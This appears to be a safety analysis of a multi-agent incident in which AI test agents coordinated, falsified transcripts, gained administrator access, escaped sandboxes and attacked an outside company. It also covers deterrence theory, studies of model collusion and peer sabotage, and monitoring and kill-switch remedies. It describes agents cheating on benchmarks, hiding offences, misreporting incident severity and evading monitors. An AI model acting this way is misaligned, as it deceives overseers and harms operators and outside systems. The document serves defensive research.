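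Becker notes that people with judicial experience generally think the chance of conviction matters more than the size of the punishment. In his model, this is true only of offenders who like taking risks. Nobody has established whether agents like taking risks, but operators have another reason to concentrate on detection when a benchmark records only a pass or a fail, since they can do little to increase the penalty.

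Deterrence depends on how likely an agent thinks it is to be caught. In July, the mistaken belief that a scorer would read transcripts seems to have deterred many agents from simply submitting the predicted flags, but it led them to look for ways to falsify the evidence rather than return to honest work.

Becker treats the chance of conviction mainly as a result of what society spends on police and courts. Agents with tools can also lower that chance themselves. Suppose the deduction is 0.5 and the agent's task is impossible. With a 90% chance of detection, the left side of the condition is 1.35, and the penalty deters. If the agent can reduce that chance to 40% by altering the record, the left side falls to 0.6, and the penalty no longer deters. A penalty therefore deters reliably only if agents can't tamper with the evidence.

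### An agent whose run is about to end

A penalty can affect an agent's choices even if the agent stops before the penalty is applied, provided training has taught the model to pursue a good score. Unlike a person who pays a fine, an ExploitGym agent would not have been worse off afterwards, because it stopped when it submitted its answer and would never have learned its score. The July agents evidently did pursue a good score, since they spent days preparing for a check that would run only after they had stopped.

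Penalties during a run can take away only what an agent still has. Suspension is a heavy penalty for an agent with three days of budget left, but almost no penalty for one with ten minutes left. Lawyers call a defendant with no assets to seize "judgment-proof". The agents that recruiters sought out in July were nearly judgment-proof, because they had little budget left or thought they could no longer pass.

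A penalty during training can work without influencing the agent that receives it, because reinforcement learning makes the penalised behaviour less likely in later copies of the model, whether or not any agent anticipated the penalty. However, if the scorer misses a cheat, training rewards both the cheat and whatever the agent did to conceal it.

An operator could also threaten to void the results of every agent on a shared channel if any one of them goes beyond its scope. Under the joining condition given earlier, this threat would matter even to an agent with nothing of its own to lose, if it gives some weight to its peers' success. But the threat would also give every agent on the channel a reason to help hide the offence, and carrying it out would punish agents that had done nothing wrong. No experiment described here has tested this approach.

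### Nothing left to lose

Stigler (1974; first published 1970) points out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a severe penalty for a small offence can encourage a larger one. A thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take 5,000. Stigler's remedy, which he calls marginal deterrence, is to increase the expected penalty with each step up in seriousness.

Agents that considered themselves "poisoned" in July thought they had already failed. As they saw it, falsifying a transcript or attacking another company could not make their score any worse.

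A scoring rule with several levels would leave such an agent with something to protect. The scores below are only an illustration.

| What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|
| Solves the task as instructed | 100 |
| Stops and reports that it can't solve the task | 30 |
| Breaks a rule, then stops and discloses it | 20 |
| Breaks a rule and hides it, and the scorer detects this | 0 |
| Attacks an outside system, and the scorer detects this | −100 |

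Assume that a hidden offence and a hidden attack on an outside system each earn 100 points if the scorer misses them. With a 90% chance of detection, an agent that has broken a rule can expect 10 points from hiding the offence, −80 from attacking and 20 from disclosing, so disclosure is its best choice. With a 50% chance, it can expect 50 points from hiding and 0 from attacking. Hiding is then better than disclosing, but the agent still has no reason to attack.

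Leniency can encourage agents to commit a first offence. If disclosure earned 60 points instead of 20, an agent could break a rule on purpose, admit it, and get twice as many points as an agent that had stopped honestly. Disclosure therefore has to earn less than an honest report but more than the expected value of hiding the offence. If detection is weak, no score satisfies both conditions. At 50% detection, disclosure would have to earn more than 50 points, and an honest report even more, which would give many agents a reason to stop trying.

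Mistaken penalties also weaken deterrence. Stigler observes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because people then gain less by obeying the law. An agent on the message board could find its predicted flag by accident and conclude that honest work was now pointless. Operators could tell agents in advance that accidental exposure doesn't disqualify them if they report it. Some agents would probably claim that deliberate exposure was accidental, so the transcript would have to show how each one found the information.

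### Written bans and enforced penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of a ban with a penalty. It simulated a Cournot market in which language models ran two competing firms that sold the same two products. In each round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could not send each other messages, but each saw up to 30 rounds of past quantities, prices and profits. Firms in this position can raise their profits by dividing the market so that each dominates one product.

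The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions banned colluding and dividing the market. In the third, a monitoring program looked for signs of market division and imposed published penalties. These began with a warning and rose through fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit to temporary suspension. A firm could reduce its penalties by competing normally again. The researchers tested each set of rules in 90 runs, spread evenly over six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

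| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Average level (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.02 |
| Published, enforced penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% | 1.82 |

Penalties reduced the average level in all six pairings. The ban had inconsistent effects. With two copies of Grok-4 Fast, the level fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with two copies of GPT-5 Mini, it rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

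Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use Becker's condition, under which a fine deters collusion when its size multiplied by the chance of being fined exceeds the extra profit from colluding. If colluding raises a firm's profit from $1,000 to $1,200 a round, a fine of 35% of the $1,200 is $420, which deters collusion when the chance of being fined is above 48%. A 100% fine deters it when the chance is above 17%.

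The threat alone was not enough, however. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs. Many firms seem to have changed their behaviour only after a warning or fine. They could do this because the game continued, whereas an agent that submits one answer and stops has no chance to learn from either.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. Firms under the penalty rules received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, while the ban was a fixed text. A condition with the notices but no fines would have shown how much the notices contributed. The program also detected collusion partly with the same measures of specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to judge the outcome. A firm that learned to stay just under the program's thresholds would have looked less collusive, and Bracale Syrnikov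 and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds may encourage this.

Other evidence on written rules is mixed. Most stuck agents broke Wang and colleagues' ban on messaging, and some models ignored Vaid's ban on cheating. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, adding its products' instructions and surrounding software could sharply reduce attacks on infrastructure, though it is unclear how much the instructions contributed. Agents seem to break written limits most often when obeying them means giving up the goal. The limits are still worth having, because they take almost no effort to add and make it easier to establish afterwards what an agent was authorised to do. Operators should measure their effect on each model, since the same ban may not restrain every model.

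### Objections and penalties from peers

Agents could also restrain one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would pay to do so. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each agent does best by keeping its tokens and taking a share of the pool.

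Agents also chose each round between a group with sanctions and a group without them. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token either to take three from another member or to give another member one. When all seven agents were in that group, one that kept its 20 tokens gained about 15.4, because contributing them would have returned only 4.6. It would lose 18 if each of the other six spent one token punishing it, so the penalties were large enough to deter this. But punishing uses up the punisher's own token while benefiting the whole group, so each agent would rather leave it to the others.

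The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier experiment. Free-riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
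| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

All the models gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that agents will spend resources to punish a peer that breaks the rules. The other main result, that models trained to reason were more likely to free-ride, is a weaker guide because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the game in early 2025, mostly with five runs per model, and METR saw no sign of free-riding among the much newer agents on the July message board.

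Cooperation in this game benefits everyone, unlike in July. A group that enforces its own norms can enforce harmful ones, as the pressure on KAM1196A to run a risky experiment shows. Letting agents penalise one another could strengthen such pressure.

An agent gives up much less by objecting than by imposing a penalty, and agents seem more willing to object. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents on a social network where AI agents write the posts and the replies. They classed 18.4% of the posts as urging action, and found that these drew a higher proportion of cautioning replies than other posts did.

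This is encouraging but weak evidence. Manik and Wang classified the text using lists of words, so a single "use" or "should" was enough for a post to count as urging action, and a comment with a word such as "risky" could count as a caution. Posts about security would tend to contain both kinds of words, whether or not anyone was objecting. Approving replies were also more common than cautioning ones overall, and at least 85% of the posts had no reply. Manik and Wang also couldn't tell whether any agent followed the instructions or changed its plans because of a warning.

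Ozer and colleagues provide better evidence that peers can have a good influence. In the teams they studied, agents cheated somewhat less often, on average, after a peer said it had reported the problem honestly. The single veto that stopped a deceptive email in July also shows that an objection can work. An operator could instruct a few agents in each group to object to out-of-scope plans, but nobody has tested whether this would stop a group that has already begun an attack.

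### A visible route to a human

Some of the July agents that considered telling a human thought they had no way to do it. An operator could give every agent a tool for messaging staff, mention it in the instructions, and state that the agent won't lose its task for using it.

Even a small number of willing agents could make this worthwhile in a large group. If each participant reports with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that a group of N produces at least one report is

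1 − (1 − r)^N

If 0.3% of participants sent a report, roughly the share of July agents that considered it, a group of 700 would produce at least one report 88% of the time, and a group of ten only 3% of the time. These figures assume that participants decide independently, which is optimistic because copies of one model may nearly all report or nearly all stay silent. None of the July agents tried to report.

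Experiments on faulty programming tasks partly test whether a permitted way to report problems keeps agents from cheating. Vaid told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. GPT-5.6 Luna agents had the same option, but all those that had seen three accepted cheats cheated. So a permitted way to report problems is enough to keep some models from cheating, but not others. These agents only had to report a fault in their own task, which is easier than reporting their peers, and Vaid did not compare them with agents that had no such option.

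No study seems to have directly tested whether a reporting tool deters agents from joining an attack. Researchers could give the tool to only some groups, have scripted peers begin an attack, and count the agents that join and the true and false reports. False reports matter because staff have to check them. If 1% of 10,000 well-behaved agents raise a false alarm, staff will have 100 messages to check while the attack continues. The researchers should also vary whether other agents can see who reported, since a group could pressure an agent that did.

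Rewards could make agents more likely to report. Competition authorities often reduce the penalty for the first cartel member to confess, which gives every member a reason to distrust the rest. If agents had a similar incentive, the expected chance of detection would rise with the size of the group. The limit on leniency applies here too, because an agent that gains more by confessing than by staying out has a reason to join and then confess.

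### What may not carry over to agents with tools

A fine in the Cournot market reduces the profit that the firm is trying to maximise. An agent with tools has a less clearly defined goal, and an operator may not know whether it gives most weight to its score, its peers or finishing the task. A penalty aimed at the wrong one will have little effect.

Detection is also much easier in a simulated market. The monitoring program had data on every quantity both firms chose, and the firms could not alter that data. The July agents, however, falsified some of their records and gained administrator access to the service they were using. For such agents, the penalty schedule matters less than whether they can tamper with the monitoring, which depends on technical limits rather than deterrence.

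Both games also kept the same players until the end. Yang and colleagues note that many tests hold membership, communication and authority constant, while deployed systems may create new agents and delegate tasks during a run. A coordinator in such a system can avoid a penalty by giving the forbidden step to an agent that is about to stop. The operator would have to penalise the agent that assigned the work as well as the one that carried it out. On the July board, where any agent could post under any name, the operator would first have to find out which agent had assigned the work.

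## Limiting what a group of agents can do

Technical limits can work even on agents that instructions and penalties would not deter, because they remove the means to act. The main limits differ in what they remove, what drawbacks they have, and how an operator would notice that they had failed.

| Measure | What it removes | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shared services | The channel between agents, and access to one another's discoveries | More services to run and update | Text planted in one group's service turns up in another group's transcripts |
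| Narrow permissions | Access that the task doesn't need | Constant updating as tasks change | Agents use a service for something unrelated to their task |
| Check actions against the assigned task | Use of valid permissions on somebody else's work | An accurate record of who is responsible for what | Harm occurs although the check allowed every action |
| Remove impossible tasks | One reason to look for a forbidden route | Expert checking, and loss of some of the hardest tasks | Agents with solvable tasks cheat too |
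| Limit parallel runs and budgets | Peers, and the time to find and organise them | Slower tests that may understate ability | Notes or tools pass from one batch to the next |
| Revoke credentials | Access to a particular system | Interruptions for legitimate users | Access returns under new credentials |
| Stop runs | Further decisions by the stopped agents | Lost work, including after false alarms | Model output or network traffic continues |

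### Three interruptions in July

The July incident gives only rough evidence of how well it works to wipe a shared service, stop runs or revoke credentials, because other things changed each time.

OpenAI brought a rebuilt Artifactory online early on July 6 and describes the loss of the old message board as a side effect of the rebuild. Agents were exchanging messages again by about 17:00 UTC on July 8, 17 to 41 hours after cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. By then OpenAI had also revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new research jobs, and blocked the routes through which agents had gained administrator access. Agents communicated despite all these measures, so wiping the message board alone probably wouldn't have stopped them. They didn't regain administrator access until July 13, but the blocked routes could explain that delay without the wipe.

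Wiping the store is still worthwhile, because doing so after July 13 would have removed the keys and code that agents reused on July 19. An operator can clear a shared service between runs after saving a copy for investigators, as OpenAI did on July 5.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped, including the attack's main coordinators. In Hugging Face's reconstruction, recorded actions fell from an average of 320 an hour on July 11 to 162 on July 12, and to 79 in the part of July 13 that the record covers. METR found that a large fraction of two batches with different start times had stopped together. Many ordinary participants were lost too, so the fall in activity can't show how much the coordinators mattered. Other agents, such as CDA23, were coordinating work by July 13, so removing only the coordinators would probably slow an attack for a day or so.

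Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access on July 13 and also asked Modal to close off the machine they had used as a base. Many other agents had already stopped by then, so revoking access was not the only reason the attack ended.

It also didn't protect OpenAI's own systems, where the leftover keys let later agents create new administrator credentials. Revoking one credential achieves little if an agent has the key that issues new ones, so an operator has to replace both the credential and the key.

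### Separate services and narrower permissions

Separating agents doesn't make any one of them less likely to find something dangerous, but it limits how many others can use the discovery. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of finding an exposed credential, and every agent can use whatever others on the same service find. With m agents per service, the expected number of agents that can use a discovery is

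1,000 × (1 − 0.999^m)

| Agents per service | Chance that at least one agent finds a credential | Expected number that can use one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 632 |
| 50 | 63% | 49 |
| 1 | 63% | 1 |

The benefit depends on actually keeping agents apart. Agents could post on the July board with only the permissions they needed to install packages, so cutting their permissions further would have stopped them from working. The restriction had to be in the package store itself, Artifactory, either by separating users or by blocking them from writing. After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research environment. This meant losing a store that had supplied agents with software without contacting public sources and had made installation more reliable.

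Narrower permissions would be more useful where agents have access they never need. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) describes a case at Cline, a coding-tool project, where an agent that sorted bug reports shared credentials with the system that published new versions. An attacker manipulated the agent and got an unauthorised version published. Separate credentials would probably have contained the damage.

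Kanchi argues that companies can't realistically fit permissions to each task, because they grant permissions by role and may change assignments every hour. This fairly describes a busy company with many long-running systems. It applies less to a laboratory test, where a program creates each agent for a single task and could give it a separate, short-lived credential at the same time.

### Checking each action against the assignment

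When permissions have to stay broad, an operator can check each action against the agent's assignment before the action takes effect. Kanchi measured how often agents exceed their assignments without such a check, and how much harm the check prevents. An action is a violation if it changes something and the system permits it but the instructions don't assign it.

Each run had two copies of one model working on separate tasks in the same simulated system. The copies often competed, whereas in July agents usually lost nothing if another agent passed.

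In one setting, each agent prepared a software release and needed machines from a shared pool before a deadline. Its role allowed it to cancel or restart the other agent's work, but its written assignment covered only its own. The reward was

R = (1 − λ) × S(own) + λ × (50 + (S(own) − S(peer)) / 2)

where S is an agent's score for its release. At λ = 0, only the agent's own result counts. At λ = 1, only the difference counts, so an agent whose release is failing gets 0 if its peer scores 100 and 50 if its peer also scores 0. Sabotage is then worth 50 points.

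Kanchi varied the reward, whether the agent's list of options included interfering with its peer, and whether the list stated the payoff from interfering. Agents had the tool for interfering in every run. The table gives the number of runs out of 52 in which an agent interfered. When the option was unlisted, no agent interfered in any of the 52 runs with the payoff stated or the 52 without.

| Reward | Option to interfere | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
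|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed with payoff | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative result | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative result | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Relative result | Listed with payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Leaving such options off an agent's list is therefore an easy precaution, but not a dependable one. In an earlier, smaller experiment, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten runs where no such option was listed. The precaution would also do little to restrain agents like those in July, which spent days looking for options nobody had offered them.

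The agent that started behind did not finish its own release in any of 1,247 runs. A simulation had shown an honest way to finish in time, but the agent may have had no realistic chance of following it. Its situation may therefore have been more like that of a July agent with an impossible task than Kanchi intended.

In the second setting, two agents handled security incidents and competed for one escalation slot. When the list included interference and its effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in nine of ten runs, and DeepSeek V3.2 interfered in all ten. The newer Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of their ten runs each.

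Kanchi reports zero violations in 100 runs for the two newer models across both settings, but the option wasn't listed in 20 of those runs. Zero violations in ten runs is also compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. GPT-6 Astra never interfered either, but it returned no text in most of its calls, so its result is weak evidence of restraint. Kanchi treats the findings as differences between particular models, which is wiser than assuming each generation will be safer.

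The newer models cited harm or fairness in about 88% of their refusals, and the assignment in only about 28%. They might therefore exceed their scope when they don't see anyone being harmed or treated unfairly.

### What the check blocked and what it missed

Kanchi then tested two checks in a revised version of the incident setting that gave both agents enough time to finish. One was a fixed rule that blocked any action on something not assigned to the agent, and the other was a smaller model that judged each action from the same assignment record. Each cell shows how many of the 40 runs had interference, then in how many the peer missed its deadline.

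| Check | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 0 | 27 / 15 | 24 / 14 |
| Fixed rule | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Judging model | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The fixed rule was certain to eliminate interference, because it blocked exactly what Kanchi counted as a violation. The drop in missed deadlines is better evidence that it helped. Under the rule, both agents finished in all 40 runs with each model, compared with no-check totals of 16 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21 for DeepSeek V3.2.

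The fixed rule added no noticeable delay. The judging model added 10 to 30 calls per run at a median of 0.82 seconds each, or roughly 8 to 25 seconds. It blocked nothing by mistake, by Kanchi's main definition, but in a separate demonstration it blocked an action that would have helped the peer, because its decision was based on whose work the action named, not the action's effect.

The same weakness let an agent overstate the severity of its own incident and take the escalation slot from its peer. The agent was allowed to set that severity, so both checks accepted the false report. Kanchi reports five such cases in 240 runs with a check, and in one of the five the peer missed its deadline. To catch this, an operator would have to compare the report with evidence that the agent doesn't control.

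These checks would have been harder to apply in July. Kanchi's simulated agents had to pass through the check and did not try to defeat it, while the July agents gained administrator access to a service they were using. A check also needs a separate identity for each agent, and OpenAI's agents had been sharing one credential until a few days earlier. With more than two agents, one that is forbidden to take a step might persuade another whose assignment allows it. Kanchi didn't test any of these complications.

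OpenAI has a similar check in Codex, its coding product, where a second model reviews actions that need extra permission. The company ran the check on a set of July transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The result is encouraging, but replaying transcripts can't show what an agent would have tried after a refusal.

### Solvable tasks, smaller groups and shorter runs

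The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved dominated the July board, but removing them might still leave many impossible tasks. The developers estimate that 30–40% of the 898 tasks, or about 269 to 359, are impossible. Even if all 198 unsolved tasks were impossible, about 71 to 161 other impossible tasks would remain. Agents may have passed those by a forbidden route, in which case the records would list them as solved.

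A safer rule is to keep only tasks for which somebody has demonstrated a permitted solution. This takes expert time and removes some tasks that are very hard but possible, which a laboratory needs to measure its strongest models. The laboratory could run the unverified tasks separately, with small groups of agents and closer monitoring. Using only solvable tasks won't prevent all unauthorised communication, since the agents on the German wiki seem to have been looking up answers that they could find.

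A smaller group is less likely to have enough agents start something for the rest to follow. In the earlier example, 25 starters were enough to draw in the rest. A group of 2,500 would have about that many, while a group of 500 would have only about five. Nobody has measured these values for real agents, so an operator can't use the example to choose a safe group size.

Running 10,000 agents in 20 batches of 500 could take up to 20 times as long as running them together. Each batch also needs separate or freshly wiped services. Otherwise, later agents will have access to what earlier ones left.

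Shorter budgets give agents less time to find one another, and in OpenAI's data, participation in the board rose with the amount of reasoning allowed. But short budgets can hide what a model can do. They also increase the share of agents near the end of their runs, the ones July's recruiters looked for. An operator that shortens budgets should therefore also separate the agents.

### Stopping runs in time

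Whether stopping runs prevents harm depends on the total delay:

time to stop = time to detect + time to decide + time to shut down

Responding to an alert can take hours, and an operator can stop only the runs it knows about. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03, but responders didn't begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents took full control of a machine outside their sandbox and created an administrator account. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work using the internal research model's family, but it later found another version of the model still running and shut that down on July 29.

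OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop model output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes this system, Control Room, which the company announced in November. Every research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Within 35 seconds of a stop order, the job can get no further output. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests, so a fault could halt research unrelated to any incident.

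The 35 seconds are the smallest part of the delay. When a model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If the reviewer had immediately decided to stop the run and Control Room had been available, the run could have stopped about 19 minutes after the model reached the internet.

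On July 11, Hugging Face's production credentials appeared on the message board 26 minutes after they first leaked. A response in 19 minutes would have kept them from the other agents. But OpenAI's August rules give responders up to 30 minutes after an alert to show it is false before they must pause the activity. With 15 minutes for detection, the total could reach about 46 minutes, which would have been too late.

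An automatic stop does not have to wait for a person to decide. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a rule that stops work when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A model's use of a message board inside the company's own network would not trigger this rule.

Cutting off a model's output also doesn't stop everything an agent has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying job can continue without the model. For example, the trip-wires from July still worked after the agents that set them had stopped, so an operator would also need to shut down the agents' machines.

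### OpenAI's remedies since August

OpenAI's technical report lists many of its remedies under the heading "Changes made", but the company was still developing several of them. Its later statements show which ones it adopted.

| Remedy | Status in August | Later status |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping research off the internet | In place for high-risk work; under way elsewhere | Frontier training offline since October 1 |
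| Isolating jobs from one another | Virtual machines required for high-risk code; other layers under way | Sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers in use |
| Monitoring reasoning and actions | Required when the strongest models use tools in training and tests | Extended to all frontier reinforcement-learning runs and tests, and internal use of Codex |
| Shutting down jobs quickly | In development | Control Room in use across research |
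| Stopping jobs without a human decision | In development | In use for detected internet access |
| Testing containment with OpenAI's own agents | First assessments under way | Continuous |

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring a written safety argument before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and described the framework as unfinished. By November, according to Raj, the company had added a requirement that every research job with agents have an approved safety case.

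In August, OpenAI was still working on other remedies. It was building training tasks to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task or stopping safely. These measures could reduce the number of agents that try to exceed their scope, but they still depend on the agents' restraint.

The September breach is the clearest evidence that the first round of isolation was inadequate. On September 20, a model in training used a network configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on October 1 with the models disconnected from the internet. The monitoring did work and gave staff time to investigate while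 the run was still active.

OpenAI then used its strongest models to look for further weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between supposedly isolated tasks among the findings. These results show that physical or network separation needs repeated testing, even after an operator has added several layers. For this reason, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) warns against relying on sandboxing alone.

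The company's other main evidence is a replay of the July records through its new monitoring. Business Today reports that the replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI's table of events lists the first internet access at 00:06 on July 8, about 76 hours before the breach. The replay therefore seems to start from a later escape, probably late on July 9, when the message board had existed for more than a day.

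A replay is also an easy test for the monitors, because OpenAI improved them after studying the same attack. It also can't show that staff would have acted on the alert. On June 27, responders had correctly traced an alert to agents using a message board but let the run continue.

Offline training has drawbacks. OpenAI replaced live web access during training with a large stored collection of web pages. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* reports Anthropic's view that complex web research is hard to simulate faithfully offline and that isolating training systems is difficult and expensive. OpenAI says its new safeguards took substantial engineering work and delayed its research.

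Outside evidence was still limited in late 2026. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safeguards and found several weaknesses, according to РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR and three other organisations will carry out longer assessments and report on them. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. The false-alarm figure would be especially useful because staff who see many false alarms may hesitate to stop a run when an alert is real.
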